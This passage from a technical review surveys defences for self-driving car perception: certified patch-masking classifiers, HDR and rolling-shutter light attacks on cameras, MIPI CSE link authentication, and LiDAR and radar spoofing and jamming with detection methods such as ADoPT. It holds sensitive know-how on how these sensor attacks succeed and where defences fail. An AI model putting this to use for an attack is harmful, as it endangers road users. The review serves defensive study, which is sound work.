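f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ in the set,

where ⊙ means applying a mask. A pair may use the same mask twice, so this includes every single mask. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, some mask, m\*, covers it completely. Under m\*, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same area blanked out, so the network answers y.

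The method can return an answer at three points, and none of them can give a wrong one:

- **All first-round answers agree.** One of them comes from m\*, which gives y, so the shared answer must be y.
- **A minority answer passes the second round.** If the answer were wrong, one of the second masks would still be m\*. It would hide the patch and produce y, which breaks the agreement, so the method would discard the wrong answer.
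- **The method falls back on the majority.** If the majority were wrong, the answer y from m\* would be in the minority. With the patch already hidden, every second mask would also give y, so the method would have returned y before reaching the fallback.

To certify an image, the researcher therefore only has to test the network on the clean version. With 36 masks, this takes 36 evaluations with one mask applied and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two, or 666 in total. If any answer is wrong, the researcher cannot certify the image, although an attack on it might still fail.

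### What the certificate is worth

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. Unlike the result of an attack experiment, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no new attack within the limit can reduce it. The table gives ImageNet results for one of the networks Xiang and colleagues used, which scored 84.8% without the defence.

| Patch size, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
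|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |

Accuracy on clean images falls by less than 1 percentage point for the smaller patches, a result few defences in this field can match. The best earlier certified defence had 54.6% accuracy on clean images and 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. With only ten classes, certified accuracy for that patch size reached 96.4%. The ten-class result may be a better guide to how a sign classifier would perform, because such a classifier has far fewer than 1,000 classes, but none of the six image datasets that Xiang and colleagues used consists of road signs.

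The check requires the correct label, so it can be run on a test set but not on the road. The 62.1% figure describes how often the guarantee would hold on similar images, but a car using the method can't determine whether the guarantee covers the sign in front of it.

Running the method takes less computation than certifying an image, but it is still slow. A clean image usually needs 36 evaluations, and each minority answer can add as many as 36 more. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per image. With fewer, larger masks, the time fell to 0.08 seconds and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

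One proposal is to protect only some of the frames in a video. If a car remembers the signs it detects, this could be enough against attacks that hide a real sign, because the car can still detect the sign in a protected frame. It would not be enough against attacks that make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because the car could remember a false sign from an unprotected frame.

*PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce computation by applying the masks to features partway through the network, so that the early layers need to run only once. But the engineer then needs access to the network's internals.

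Detecting a patch may be enough if the car has a reliable fallback. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, detects a patch but doesn't recover the right label. With the same masks as PatchCleanser and a 2% patch, it reached a certified figure of up to 74.3%, higher than PatchCleanser's because it guarantees only detection. But an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose. Xiang and colleagues point out that this could disable a fully driverless car, which has no human to take over.

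### From one label to many objects

PatchCleanser returns one label for the whole image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the same double masking to classifiers that label several objects in an image, but driving also requires locating them.

Comparing predictions under different masks is harder for a detector than for a classifier. A mask may completely cover a small sign, so its box disappears even in an unattacked image. The PatchCleanser proof then doesn't apply, because it requires the network to give correct predictions on masked images.

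DetectorGuard tackles the narrower problem of noticing when a detector has missed an object. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one component looks for areas that seem to contain an object, and another checks whether the detector's boxes account for them. If an area has no matching box, the system raises an alarm. This can reveal a hidden stop sign, but it doesn't restore the sign to the detector's output.

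ObjectSeeker is designed to recover objects hidden by a patch. It runs the detector on many masked versions of the image and doesn't require information about the patch's size, shape or position. Its certificate covers hiding attacks with a single patch per image.

Ma and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker outside that limit, as most of their images contained several people, each with a patch. Under attack, the two detectors that ObjectSeeker supports had an average mAP of 49.7 with it and about 70 without any defence. The certificate never covered several patches, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that a certified defence can make detection worse than having no defence when its assumptions fail. ObjectSeeker also runs the detector repeatedly, and Wu and colleagues measured its running time at 96.6 times that of the detector alone.

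### A certificate for a road sign

Suppose a detector has found a stop sign and passes a tight crop 224 pixels wide to a sign classifier protected by PatchCleanser. If the real sign is 75 centimetres wide, the 32-pixel patch in the worked example represents a sticker about 11 centimetres square. Each mask hides an area 21 centimetres square.

The car designer has to guess the largest sticker an attacker will use, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real one is bigger. Guessing too high is fairly safe. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times the real area, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy fell gradually. But to cover a sticker half as wide as the sign, the masks would have to be 130 pixels wide, and two of them could hide up to two-thirds of the crop, so few signs would remain readable under every pair of masks.

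The patch's shape also matters. When Xiang and colleagues extended the masks to cover rectangles of any proportions, certified accuracy against a smaller patch, covering 1% of the image, fell from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures.

The single-patch assumption fits roadside attacks poorly. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers on one sign, and a second sticker costs an attacker almost nothing. PatchCleanser can cover two patches by treating every pair of masks as one larger mask. Certification must then check combinations of up to four masks, and 36 masks can form 58,905 groups of four. In another sample of 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

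Applying the masks to the whole camera frame instead of a crop creates a further problem, because the sticker takes up more pixels as the car approaches. With the same camera as before, a 15-centimetre sticker is 2 pixels wide at 75 metres and 30 pixels wide at 5 metres. The masks must be at least 30 pixels wide to cover it at close range, but a stop sign at 75 metres is only 10 pixels wide, so a single mask could cover it completely. Cropping each sign first avoids this, but if the sticker prevents the detector from finding the sign, the classifier has no crop to check.

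The remaining assumption is that the object is still recognisable when partly covered. A stop sign probably meets this better than most, since its shape, colour and lettering all identify it. A speed limit sign doesn't meet it if a mask covers the first digit of 30 or 80, because the rest of the sign is the same for both. The network will therefore be wrong under that mask for at least one of the two signs. Smaller masks would help when the sticker covers only part of the digit, but they require many more evaluations. If the sticker covers the whole digit, the image no longer shows which limit applies.

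## Can the camera and its data link resist interference?

Filters, purifiers and masks can only work with the picture they receive. An attacker can spoil that picture before it reaches them, by aiming light, sound or radio waves at the camera or by replacing the image on its way to the car's computer. The countermeasures come mostly from optics, sensor design and cryptography. A carmaker can often add a filter in a software update, but it usually has to choose these countermeasures while designing the car.

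### Strong light and high dynamic range

Each cell of an image sensor collects electric charge during an exposure and can hold only a limited amount. Once a cell is full, it gives its maximum reading no matter how much more light arrives, so a saturated part of the image shows no detail. A camera normally prevents this by shortening the exposure or lowering the gain (signal amplification). The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) explains that blinding occurs when the camera can't reduce these enough. The attack it describes worked only at distances of 50 centimetres to 2 metres. In their *SoK*, Kühr and colleagues used a laser to interfere with a camera from 10 metres away.

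High dynamic range (HDR) imaging counters saturation by combining short and long exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) gives exposure times of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds for one commercial design. The shortest exposure collects about 1/62 as much light as the longest, so it can record light about 62 times brighter before it saturates. Software typically divides each reading by its exposure time to put them all on one brightness scale, then combines them, giving little weight to saturated readings.

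In the test by Kühr and colleagues, switching on HDR let the detector find a stop sign that it had missed under the laser. The laser, a commercial rangefinder, was directly below the sign and pointed into the lens. Many pixels around the sign had the same red value with and without HDR, because the laser saturated them either way. But the green and blue values were stronger with HDR, which made the colours easier to tell apart and may explain why the detector found the sign. A second, reference stop sign scored at least 0.9995 throughout, so the glare affected only part of the image. HDR could not have helped if the laser had saturated the whole sign in every exposure.

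HDR sensors are already common in cars, so this defence costs a carmaker little extra. Its drawback is motion artefacts, because the exposures happen one after another. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cyclist crossing the road 20 metres ahead at 5 metres a second moves about 14 pixels across the image during the three exposures above.

### Pulsed light against HDR

Merging exposures also assumes that the lighting stays the same while the camera takes them. For an exposure of length T_b, let X_b be the light collected from the scene and Q_b the light added by an attacker. The software then estimates the brightness as

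(X_b + Q_b) / T_b.

Under a steady lamp, Q_b grows in proportion to T_b, so every estimate rises by the same amount and they still agree. If the lamp pulses, one exposure may collect more of the added light than the others. The estimates disagree, and merging them can produce an image that is too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

Domeke and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind the HDR test, tried this on seven cameras in low indoor light. They compared regular pulses with steady light and with randomly timed flashes. Under regular pulses, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a home security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light. Some of the other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures.

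The choice of reference makes these figures look worse than they are. The security camera's median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under regular pulses, so even a frame as dark as the unlit scene would count as more than 80% darker than one under steady light. The camera still responded as if the scene were poorly visible, switching on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with regular pulses and in none of the 20 control trials. HDR can't be the whole explanation, because a camera running without it also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30% of frames, depending on the comparison.

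Domeke and colleagues also tested a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light source 3 metres in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the part of the image showing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display stopped showing either a planned path or a blocked one. This test compared pulsed light with no added light, so ordinary dazzle may account for much of the effect. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance.

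One proposed defence is software that checks the camera's exposures before merging them into one image. It calculates a brightness statistic for each exposure and compares it with a clean or recent reference. If one exposure deviates too far, the software leaves it out and builds the image from the others. In 756 simulated night-time cases with interference in the longest of three exposures, the software rejected the affected exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the brightness of the final image fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

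That result is promising, but only for a narrow case. The method drops at most one exposure, and Domeke and colleagues didn't test interference in two exposures at once or in one of the shorter ones. They acknowledge that a harmless change in lighting could also trigger a rejection. At night, the headlights of an oncoming car might do this. Dropping the longest exposure removes the best record of the shadows, where a pedestrian in dark clothes could be. The unoptimised prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, more than three frames at 30 frames a second.

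Some HDR sensors avoid the problem by recording bright and dark detail at the same time, for example with two light-sensitive elements in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues don't expect their attack to transfer directly to these sensors, but they didn't test any.

### Stripes from flickering light

Many car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of the image one after another. Light that flickers quickly can therefore brighten some rows and miss others. Following the description in *Invisible Perturbations* (2020), the brightness of row i is proportional to

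∫ (α + β·f(t)) dt, taken from t_i to t_i + T,

where t_i is the moment when the row's exposure starts, T is the exposure time, α is the ordinary light, β is the greatest strength of the attacker's light, and f(t) describes the flicker on a scale from 0 to 1. If T is short, neighbouring groups of rows collect different amounts of light and the picture shows stripes. If T is long compared with the flicker, every row collects about the same amount and the stripes fade.

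Fine stripes are therefore mainly a problem in good light, when exposures are short, whereas pulsed light disrupted HDR most in the dark. Longer exposures would weaken the stripes, but they would blur anything that moves and, in daylight, saturate the image unless the lens had a darkening filter.

*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reports the effect of a modulated laser on eight cameras. Stripes appeared in images from all seven cameras with a rolling shutter, but not from the one with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once. In simulations on recorded footage, the most damaging stripes hid more than half of the objects that two detectors had found.

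A global shutter limits the attack to ordinary blinding, since the light still reaches the sensor. It requires extra memory on the sensor or a different type of sensor. Retrofitting existing cameras would cost far more than choosing a global shutter at the start.

Kühr and colleagues also list randomising the readout as an option. If the sensor exposes the rows in an unpredictable order and the software then puts them back in place, a solid stripe breaks up into scattered bright lines. A median filter could remove many of these, because most of the neighbouring rows would be clean. However, neighbouring rows would no longer record the scene at nearly the same moment. At 30 frames a second, they could be up to 33 milliseconds apart. The cyclist in the earlier example would move about 8 pixels in that time, so the cyclist's outline would look frayed.

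The car could also vary when each frame starts. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the stripes must produce the same wrong answer over many consecutive frames to make a car misread a sign. If the flicker doesn't match the camera's timing, the stripes roll across the sign. Domeke and colleagues suggest small random timing shifts against pulsed light too, but they haven't tested them and warn that other parts of the system may expect regular timing. Such shifts would help less against stripes meant only to hide objects, since the simulated stripes hid objects without a fixed position in the frame.

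### Recognising the stripes

If a carmaker can't change the sensor, it can still use software to look for traces of interference. *They See Me Rollin'* compares two methods. The simpler one measures how much each frame differs from the previous one and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set so that normal footage caused no false alarms, it detected every blinding attack but only 6.55% of stripe attacks, even in the scenario worst for the attacker. Stripes often change the picture no more than ordinary traffic does.

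The other method adds a small classifier to the first layer of the car's existing detector, where the network responds to simple features such as edges and lines. Training changes only the added classifier. Its four versions labelled between 98.8% and 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly and added almost no computing time. The most accurate version missed seven attacks and raised nine false alarms. If half of the test frames were clean, the false alarm rate is about one in 200 clean frames, or nine a minute at 30 frames a second.

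All the stripes used in training and testing came from one surveillance camera, and the researchers pasted them onto driving footage. The results don't show how well the classifier would work with a different camera or against an attacker who shapes the stripes to evade it. A carmaker that buys a sealed network from a supplier might also be unable to connect anything to its first layer.

### Infrared light, sound and radio waves

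Kühr and colleagues found no study devoted purely to defending the image sensor, so the evidence for the remaining physical countermeasures is thin.

Image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, so an infrared lamp can dazzle a camera without anyone in the car noticing. Kühr and colleagues gave their highest risk rating to one such attack, which has a range of up to 10 metres. A near-infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor blocks this light but lets visible light through. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes the idea as promising but in need of further experiments, and predicts that it would make attacks harder but not impossible.

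If the filter lets through 1% of infrared light, an attacker needs a lamp 100 times as powerful or must bring the same lamp ten times closer, because light weakens with the square of the distance. The filter doesn't protect against a visible laser. It also prevents the camera from using infrared light, which some researchers have used to improve pedestrian detection.

Sound can disturb cameras that move their lens to focus or to steady the image. An image stabiliser relies on a motion sensor with tiny vibrating parts. Sound at the right pitch can shake those parts, and the stabiliser blurs the picture by correcting for movement that isn't happening. A fixed lens without a stabiliser removes this weakness, but the camera can no longer refocus or compensate for real vibration. If the car needs a stabiliser, engineers can cushion the motion sensor or compare its readings with those of another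 elsewhere in the car. Since the published acoustic attacks worked only from within 10 centimetres, expensive protection may not be worthwhile.

Radio waves can induce small voltages in a camera's wiring, which add false brightness to the picture if they arise before the sensor converts its measurements into digital values. Kühr and colleagues reviewed one such attack, which worked from less than a metre away on charge-coupled devices (CCDs), a sensor type that some global-shutter cameras use. A conductive housing and a shielded cable weaken the interference but add weight and expense, and the housing still needs an opening for the lens. Once the picture is digital, interference can affect it only by changing individual bits, and the receiving computer can check for such changes.

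### From checksum to keyed code

The MIPI Alliance, an industry group, maintains the CSI-2 standard for the link between camera and computer. In 2021, it added safety functions called Camera Service Extensions (CSE). According to Image Sensors World's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Interface* (2021), these include a 32-bit checksum, a frame counter to detect lost or repeated frames, and a message counter to detect when the data has stopped.

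A checksum is a short number that the camera calculates from the image data and sends with it. The computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. Random corruption would go unnoticed only about once in four billion cases. But the calculation is not secret, so someone who replaces the image can attach a correct checksum to the new one.

A message authentication code closes this gap by using a secret key K, which only the camera and the computer hold. For frame number n with image data x_n, the camera calculates

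c_n = MAC_K(n, x_n)

and sends n, x_n and c_n together. The computer calculates the code again from the n and x_n that it received. It accepts the frame only if the two codes match and n is higher than the number of the last accepted frame. Without the key, an intruder can only guess, and a guess at a code of b bits is right with a probability of 1 in 2^b. For 64 bits, that is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

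The frame number matters because an intruder could record genuine frames of an empty junction, with their valid codes, and play them back when a pedestrian is crossing. The old frames carry old numbers, so the computer rejects them. The intruder can't change the numbers without invalidating the codes, which cover them too.

Authentication lets the car detect forged frames, but an intruder with access to the cable can still cut it or corrupt every frame. The car can detect that it has lost the camera, but it then needs a fallback.

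### The MIPI specifications and their adoption

Version 2.0 of CSE added the keyed codes. It is one of three security specifications that the MIPI Alliance released in October 2024. Before the video starts, the camera and the computer authenticate each other and set up a secure session. The authentication should also expose a counterfeit replacement camera.

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes two main options for the codes, both based on the widely used AES encryption standard. One only detects tampering and suits sensors with limited hardware. The other is faster and can also encrypt the images to protect privacy, but it needs dedicated circuits.

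The designer also chooses how often the camera sends a code. With one code per frame, the computer can't confirm any part of the picture until the whole frame has arrived. More frequent codes allow earlier checks but add data and calculations. The specifications also allow a camera to protect only part of each image, or none of it, to save power and limit heat. A label such as "supports CSE 2.0" therefore doesn't show how much protection is switched on in a particular car.

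Protecting the images alone is not enough, because the computer also sends commands to the camera, for instance to set the exposure. An intruder who altered those commands could make the camera produce badly overexposed frames that still carry valid codes. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a fourth specification, released in December 2025, that covers this control channel. The article also announces an optional mode that halves the number of steps needed to set up a secure video connection, so the first pictures arrive sooner after the car starts. The alliance scheduled the necessary updates for 2026. Only its members can read the security specifications, which makes it harder for outside researchers to look for weaknesses.

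Chip suppliers have been the first to adopt the common standard. The sensor maker OMNIVISION (2021) was already advertising cybersecurity features in a car sensor before the standard existed. In October 2025, the company announced an eight-megapixel sensor for exterior car cameras that supports CSE 2.0. Traiger's *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard* (2025) reports that OMNIVISION planned to provide samples from November 2025 and start mass production in the last quarter of 2026. The report names no carmaker that will use the sensor, and cars with it can hardly be on the road in large numbers yet. The processor at the other end of the cable must also support the standard, and Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* presents a security product for CSE 2.0.

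### What a valid code proves

A valid code proves that the frame came from a device holding the secret key and that nobody has altered it since that device calculated the code. It doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the scene. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign or projects a false sign onto a wall, the camera records it correctly and attaches a valid code. Frames with laser glare, stripes or badly merged exposures also get valid codes, because these affect the picture before the sensor chip sends it.

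MIPI Alliance describes the protection as running from the sensor chip to the processor chip, so malicious software on the car's computer could still alter the image after the check and before the detector receives it. The table shows which manipulations each method can detect on a fully protected image.

| Manipulation | Checksum | Keyed code | Keyed code with frame number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise changes some bits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
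| An intruder on the cable substitutes a new image | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder on the cable replays an old frame | No | No | Yes |
| A sticker, a projection or light aimed at the lens | No | No | No |
| Software alters the image after the check | No | No | No |

CSI-2 can also carry LiDAR and radar data, so the same codes can protect those sensors' links. As with the camera, the codes can't show whether a measurement is true. If a LiDAR measures a false laser echo, the resulting point still carries a valid code. When the camera and the LiDAR disagree, valid codes on both data streams help narrow down the cause, because tampering on the cables is then unlikely. The car can look for the fault in the scene, the sensors or its own software.

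## How can false or missing LiDAR and radar returns be detected?

Even with a secure data link, an attacker can make a LiDAR report a car that isn't there by shining light into the sensor. The LiDAR calculates distance from the round-trip time t of a light pulse (d = c·t / 2, where c is the speed of light), so an error of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in t moves a point by 15 metres. The sensor takes the direction of each point from where it was aiming, so a false pulse can only move a point nearer or farther along that line.

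An attacker can time pulses so that the false points form the shape of a car. The same technique can erase a real car by moving its points elsewhere, such as into the zone just in front of the sensor, where most LiDARs discard readings as unreliable. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) notes that a LiDAR treats a missing return as the absence of an object, so an erased car can look like open road.

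Jamming needs less precision. The attacker floods the sensor with strong pulses, which scatter the points in part of the scene to random distances. Real objects there lose their shape in the point cloud, so the detector no longer finds them.

### Making the pulses harder to imitate

An attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire to make false points form a chosen shape. Older LiDARs fire in a fixed rhythm, but many newer ones randomly vary the timing of each pulse. Manufacturers added this feature to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. If the sensor fires one microsecond earlier than the attacker expected, the false echo seems to have taken one microsecond longer, and the sensor places the point 150 metres too far away. The error changes from pulse to pulse, so the points of a false car scatter along their lines of sight.

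A pulse fingerprint helps the sensor recognise its own light. The sensor sends two pulses a set gap apart and ignores echoes without that gap. A longer sequence would be harder to match by chance, but eye safety limits the total laser power, so each of N pulses gets only 1/N of it. According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), the sensor's range then falls to roughly 1/√N of what it was, so a four-pulse fingerprint would cut a 200-metre range to 100 metres. The paper suggests looking for better codes with few pulses, or using a wavelength that the eye tolerates better.

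In a challenge-response check, the sensor skips pulses at random moments but keeps its receiver on. Without a pulse there can be no echo, so any strong signal must come from another source. If the sensor skips 1% of its pulses and an attacker tries to inject 200 points per scan at predicted times, the chance that none of them arrives during a skipped pulse is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Over two scans, it is under 2%. Skipping these pulses loses 1% of the sensor's points. A single unexpected signal wouldn't prove an attack, because it could be a stray pulse from another vehicle's LiDAR.

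An attacker could pass this check by responding only to pulses that arrive. But such a response can't reach the sensor sooner than a real echo from the attacker's device would, so the false object can't appear closer than the device. A jammer that fires continuously would be easy to detect during a silence, although detecting it doesn't recover the lost points.

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* lists further proposals from Shin and colleagues in 2017, including narrowing the receiving angle and sending pulses in random directions. According to the survey, these proposals don't meet all of its criteria for a good defence, one of which is detecting an attack quickly.

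### Older and newer LiDARs under attack

Sato and colleagues studied nine commercial LiDARs, three older and six newer, in a paper presented at NDSS in 2024. Earlier spoofing research had used almost only one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16. With better optics and electronics, Sato's team injected more than 6,000 false points into that sensor, spread over more than 80 degrees of its view, compared with about 200 points in previous attacks that drew false objects. The new points were typically off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. A realistic car just ahead takes about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so this equipment could draw a complete one.

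However, the VLP-16 was the only one of the seven sensors in the injection tests on which the researchers could draw a chosen shape. The other older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models all had random timing or a fingerprint, either of which made it practically impossible to control the shape.

The researchers could still inject points at random distances. They injected about 19,000 into one newer model and only 28 into another, but they had no laser of the right wavelength for the second, so the low count is little evidence of how good its defences are. The Hesai XT32, the only one of the seven sensors with a fingerprint, let through 113 points, probably because some of the random pulses happened to have the right gap.

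Sato and colleagues tested how detectors respond to scattered points by adding a false car to recorded scenes and shifting its points by the timing errors they had measured on real sensors. With fixed timing, the false car fooled five detector designs in 80 to 100% of cases. With random timing, the average for each design fell to between 16 and 34%. These detectors were trained on one dataset, and the choice of dataset made a large difference. The table shows the attack's success rate against one design, PointPillars, trained on five datasets.

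| Training data | Fixed timing | Random timing, average of five sensors |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes reported a car even when only 10 of its points remained. This sensitivity helps a detector find a real car that is mostly hidden, and these two versions resisted erasure better than the others. But it also lets a few stray points produce a false car. A carmaker therefore can't judge a LiDAR's random timing without testing the detector that will use its data.

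Sato and colleagues recommend as much timing randomness as possible, but their results don't consistently support this advice. Against PointPillars trained on KITTI, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with a sensor whose timing typically shifted points by 1.5 metres, but 60% of the time with one that shifted them by up to 191 metres. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because any detected object that overlapped the intended position at all counted as a success.

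Fingerprinting did little to stop attacks that add false cars. When the researchers let through only 100 randomly chosen points, to imitate the XT32, the attacks' success rate fell by just 3% on average. The same level of protection reduced the success of erasure attacks by 63%, because a car that loses 100 points is usually still easy to detect, whereas 100 false points can be enough to suggest a car.

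Random timing was less useful against jamming, because a jammer doesn't need to predict when the sensor will fire. In a simulation, a car travelling at 40 km/h with a randomly timed LiDAR hit a stationary vehicle in all ten trials when jamming began at 17 metres or more, while a car with the fingerprinted XT32 never hit it.

### Tests at driving speed

The 2024 measurements used stationary sensors within about 10 metres of the attacker. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested equipment that could follow a LiDAR on a car approaching from 110 metres away at up to 60 km/h. They worked on a private road and assumed that the road was straight and flat and that the attacker knew the sensor's height.

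They also developed a stronger form of jamming that uses knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. It worked despite the fingerprinting that had prevented every simulated collision in the first study. In a stationary test, it removed 96% of the points in the targeted part of the XT32's view and all of them on another fingerprinted model, the Hesai AT128. Ordinary jamming had removed at most about 20%. With the XT32 under attack, a detector missed a parked car 12 metres away 98% of the time.

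In road tests, the researchers tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. Ordinary jamming of a randomly timed LiDAR succeeded at least 96% of the time at distances of 20 to 70 metres, at every speed from 10 to 60 km/h. The results for the stronger attack on the fingerprinted AT128 are harder to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Detected without an attack | Attack success at 60 km/h |
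|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 32% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 70% | 100% |
| 50–70 m | 100% | 100% |

Beyond 50 metres, the attack clearly worked, since the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector would have missed the pedestrian about half the time without the attack, which matches the reported success rate. The researchers attribute the lower success rate at close range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's signal, and expect better equipment to fix this.

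Speed didn't protect the older sensors from false objects either. With the vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, the researchers injected a false wall averaging about 1,000 points into a LiDAR with fixed timing when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away.

Sato and colleagues still consider newer LiDARs essential. They urge manufacturers to strengthen the random timing and fingerprints, which were designed to prevent interference rather than attacks. A second LiDAR may help less than expected, because sensors that scan the same area interfere with each other, so only one is likely to cover each area.

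### Random waveforms in radar

Radar can also make its signal unpredictable by changing how fast the frequency rises in each sweep, so that an attacker has to guess the rate. The radar calculates distance from the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies. Suppose the outgoing frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond. An echo from 30 metres away arrives 0.2 microseconds late, so the difference stays at 2 megahertz throughout the sweep. If a false signal rises by 9 megahertz per microsecond instead, the difference changes by 1 megahertz every microsecond, which the radar would read as a 15-metre change in distance. The false echo therefore spreads over many distances instead of forming the sharp peak of a real object.

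An attacker who records the radar's wave and sends it back automatically matches its rate. But as long as the recording doesn't also work for the next sweep, the added delay can only make the false object appear farther away than the attacker's device, as with LiDAR. Random waveforms help less against jamming, because the jamming signal, even when spread out, still adds noise that can hide a weak echo, such as one from a pedestrian.

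### Does the object block the view?

If false points get through the sensor, software can still check whether they behave like a solid object. A solid object stops laser pulses, so the LiDAR should record few points behind it. CARLO, a defence from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), applies this idea to each box that the detector reports. One way to express the check is

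r = N_behind / N_total,

where N_total is the number of points along all the laser rays that pass through the box, and N_behind is the number of those points that lie behind it. For a real car, r is close to 0, though some pulses pass through the windows. Suppose that 2,000 rays point at the box and the attacker can place 200 false points. The other 1,800 rays continue to the road or a building, so r is 0.9 and the box is probably empty. CARLO can also compare how much of the box is free space and how much is hidden from view.

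Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, describe a related defence called Shadow-Catcher, which examines the region behind an object that laser light can't reach. For a LiDAR at height H and an object of height h at distance d, the shadow on flat ground has a length of

s = d·h / (H − h), if h < H.

A car 1.5 metres high, 10 metres from a LiDAR mounted at 2 metres, hides the 30 metres of road behind it. If the LiDAR records road surface in that shadow, the returns that appear to show the car may be false.

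Both defences were designed for attackers who can place only a limited number of false points. A LiDAR typically reports one point per ray, so each false point replaces the real return from farther along that ray. If an attacker fills the outline of a car with 2,000 false points, the background behind it disappears, which creates the shadow. The 2020 paper assumed at most 200 false points because that was theAttack equipment's limit with a VLP-16. Sato and colleagues injected more than 30 times as many into the same LiDAR model and concluded that the assumption behind both defences no longer holds.

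This applies fully only to the VLP-16, because Sato and colleagues could not draw a complete car on any other sensor. On a sensor with random timing, many of the false points should land in front of or behind the box, so the false car would still look partly transparent. They recommend that future software checks focus on newer sensors, where the attacker has less control.

### Does the object have a past?

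A real car doesn't normally appear suddenly in the middle of an empty road, so checking how objects move over time can help identify false ones. 3D-TC2, described by Cho and colleagues, converts point clouds into flat images, predicts how objects will move and compares the prediction with the boxes the detector reports. The method needs accurate boxes, which the detector often fails to draw for small or distant objects such as pedestrians.

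ADoPT, Cho and colleagues' own method, works directly on the points. It estimates how each point moved between recent scans, a calculation known as scene flow. It searches for movements that make the points of one scan line up with those of the next, while penalising neighbouring points that move in different directions. The search minimises

L = α·L_match + β·L_coherence,

where L_match measures the remaining distance between the two sets of points, L_coherence measures how differently neighbouring points in a cluster move, and α and β set the balance. Without the second term, points from a real object could drift towards a false one that has just appeared.

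ADoPT uses these movements to shift the points from several past scans to where they should be now, then overlays the new scan. It groups nearby points into clusters and removes every cluster that contains a point from a past scan. If any cluster remains, it consists only of new points, and the system raises an alarm.

Cho and colleagues calculate that repeating the full search for each of 10 past scans, at 0.1 seconds per search, would cause a delay of 10 seconds. They avoid this by running one new search per scan and reusing the earlier movements.

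In tests on nuScenes recordings, ADoPT detected more than 85% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 10%. If a LiDAR scans ten times a second, a rate just under 10% per scan would mean nearly one false alarm a second, so the car couldn't brake for each one.

Cho and colleagues also compared ADoPT with CARLO and 3D-TC2 on false pedestrians. ADoPT's detection rate was 1.7 to 2 times as high as theirs, so neither of the older methods can have detected more than 59% of the attacked scans. Their false-alarm rates were 4.4 to 10.5 times as high as ADoPT's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CARLO because the false pedestrians were denser than the objects Cho and colleagues say it defends against, which are sparse false objects of up to 64 points, such as a car that a person would hardly recognise in the point cloud.

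None of the false objects in these tests had more than 200 points. A denser object shouldn't escape ADoPT just because it has more points, since the method checks whether an object was present earlier rather than looking for missing points. A false car that approaches from a distance is a more serious problem. If it first appears far away, where real cars also come into view, and then approaches at a believable speed, its earlier points become part of the history that ADoPT uses for comparison. The *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes a persistent moving object as a more feasible way to cause hard braking than one that suddenly appears within 5 metres. ADoPT would also need to avoid raising an alarm when a real pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry.

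ADoPT can't detect an erased car because it looks only for new clusters. A check for missing objects would have to look for past clusters that have no counterpart in the new scan, then distinguish an erased car from one that had driven behind a building.

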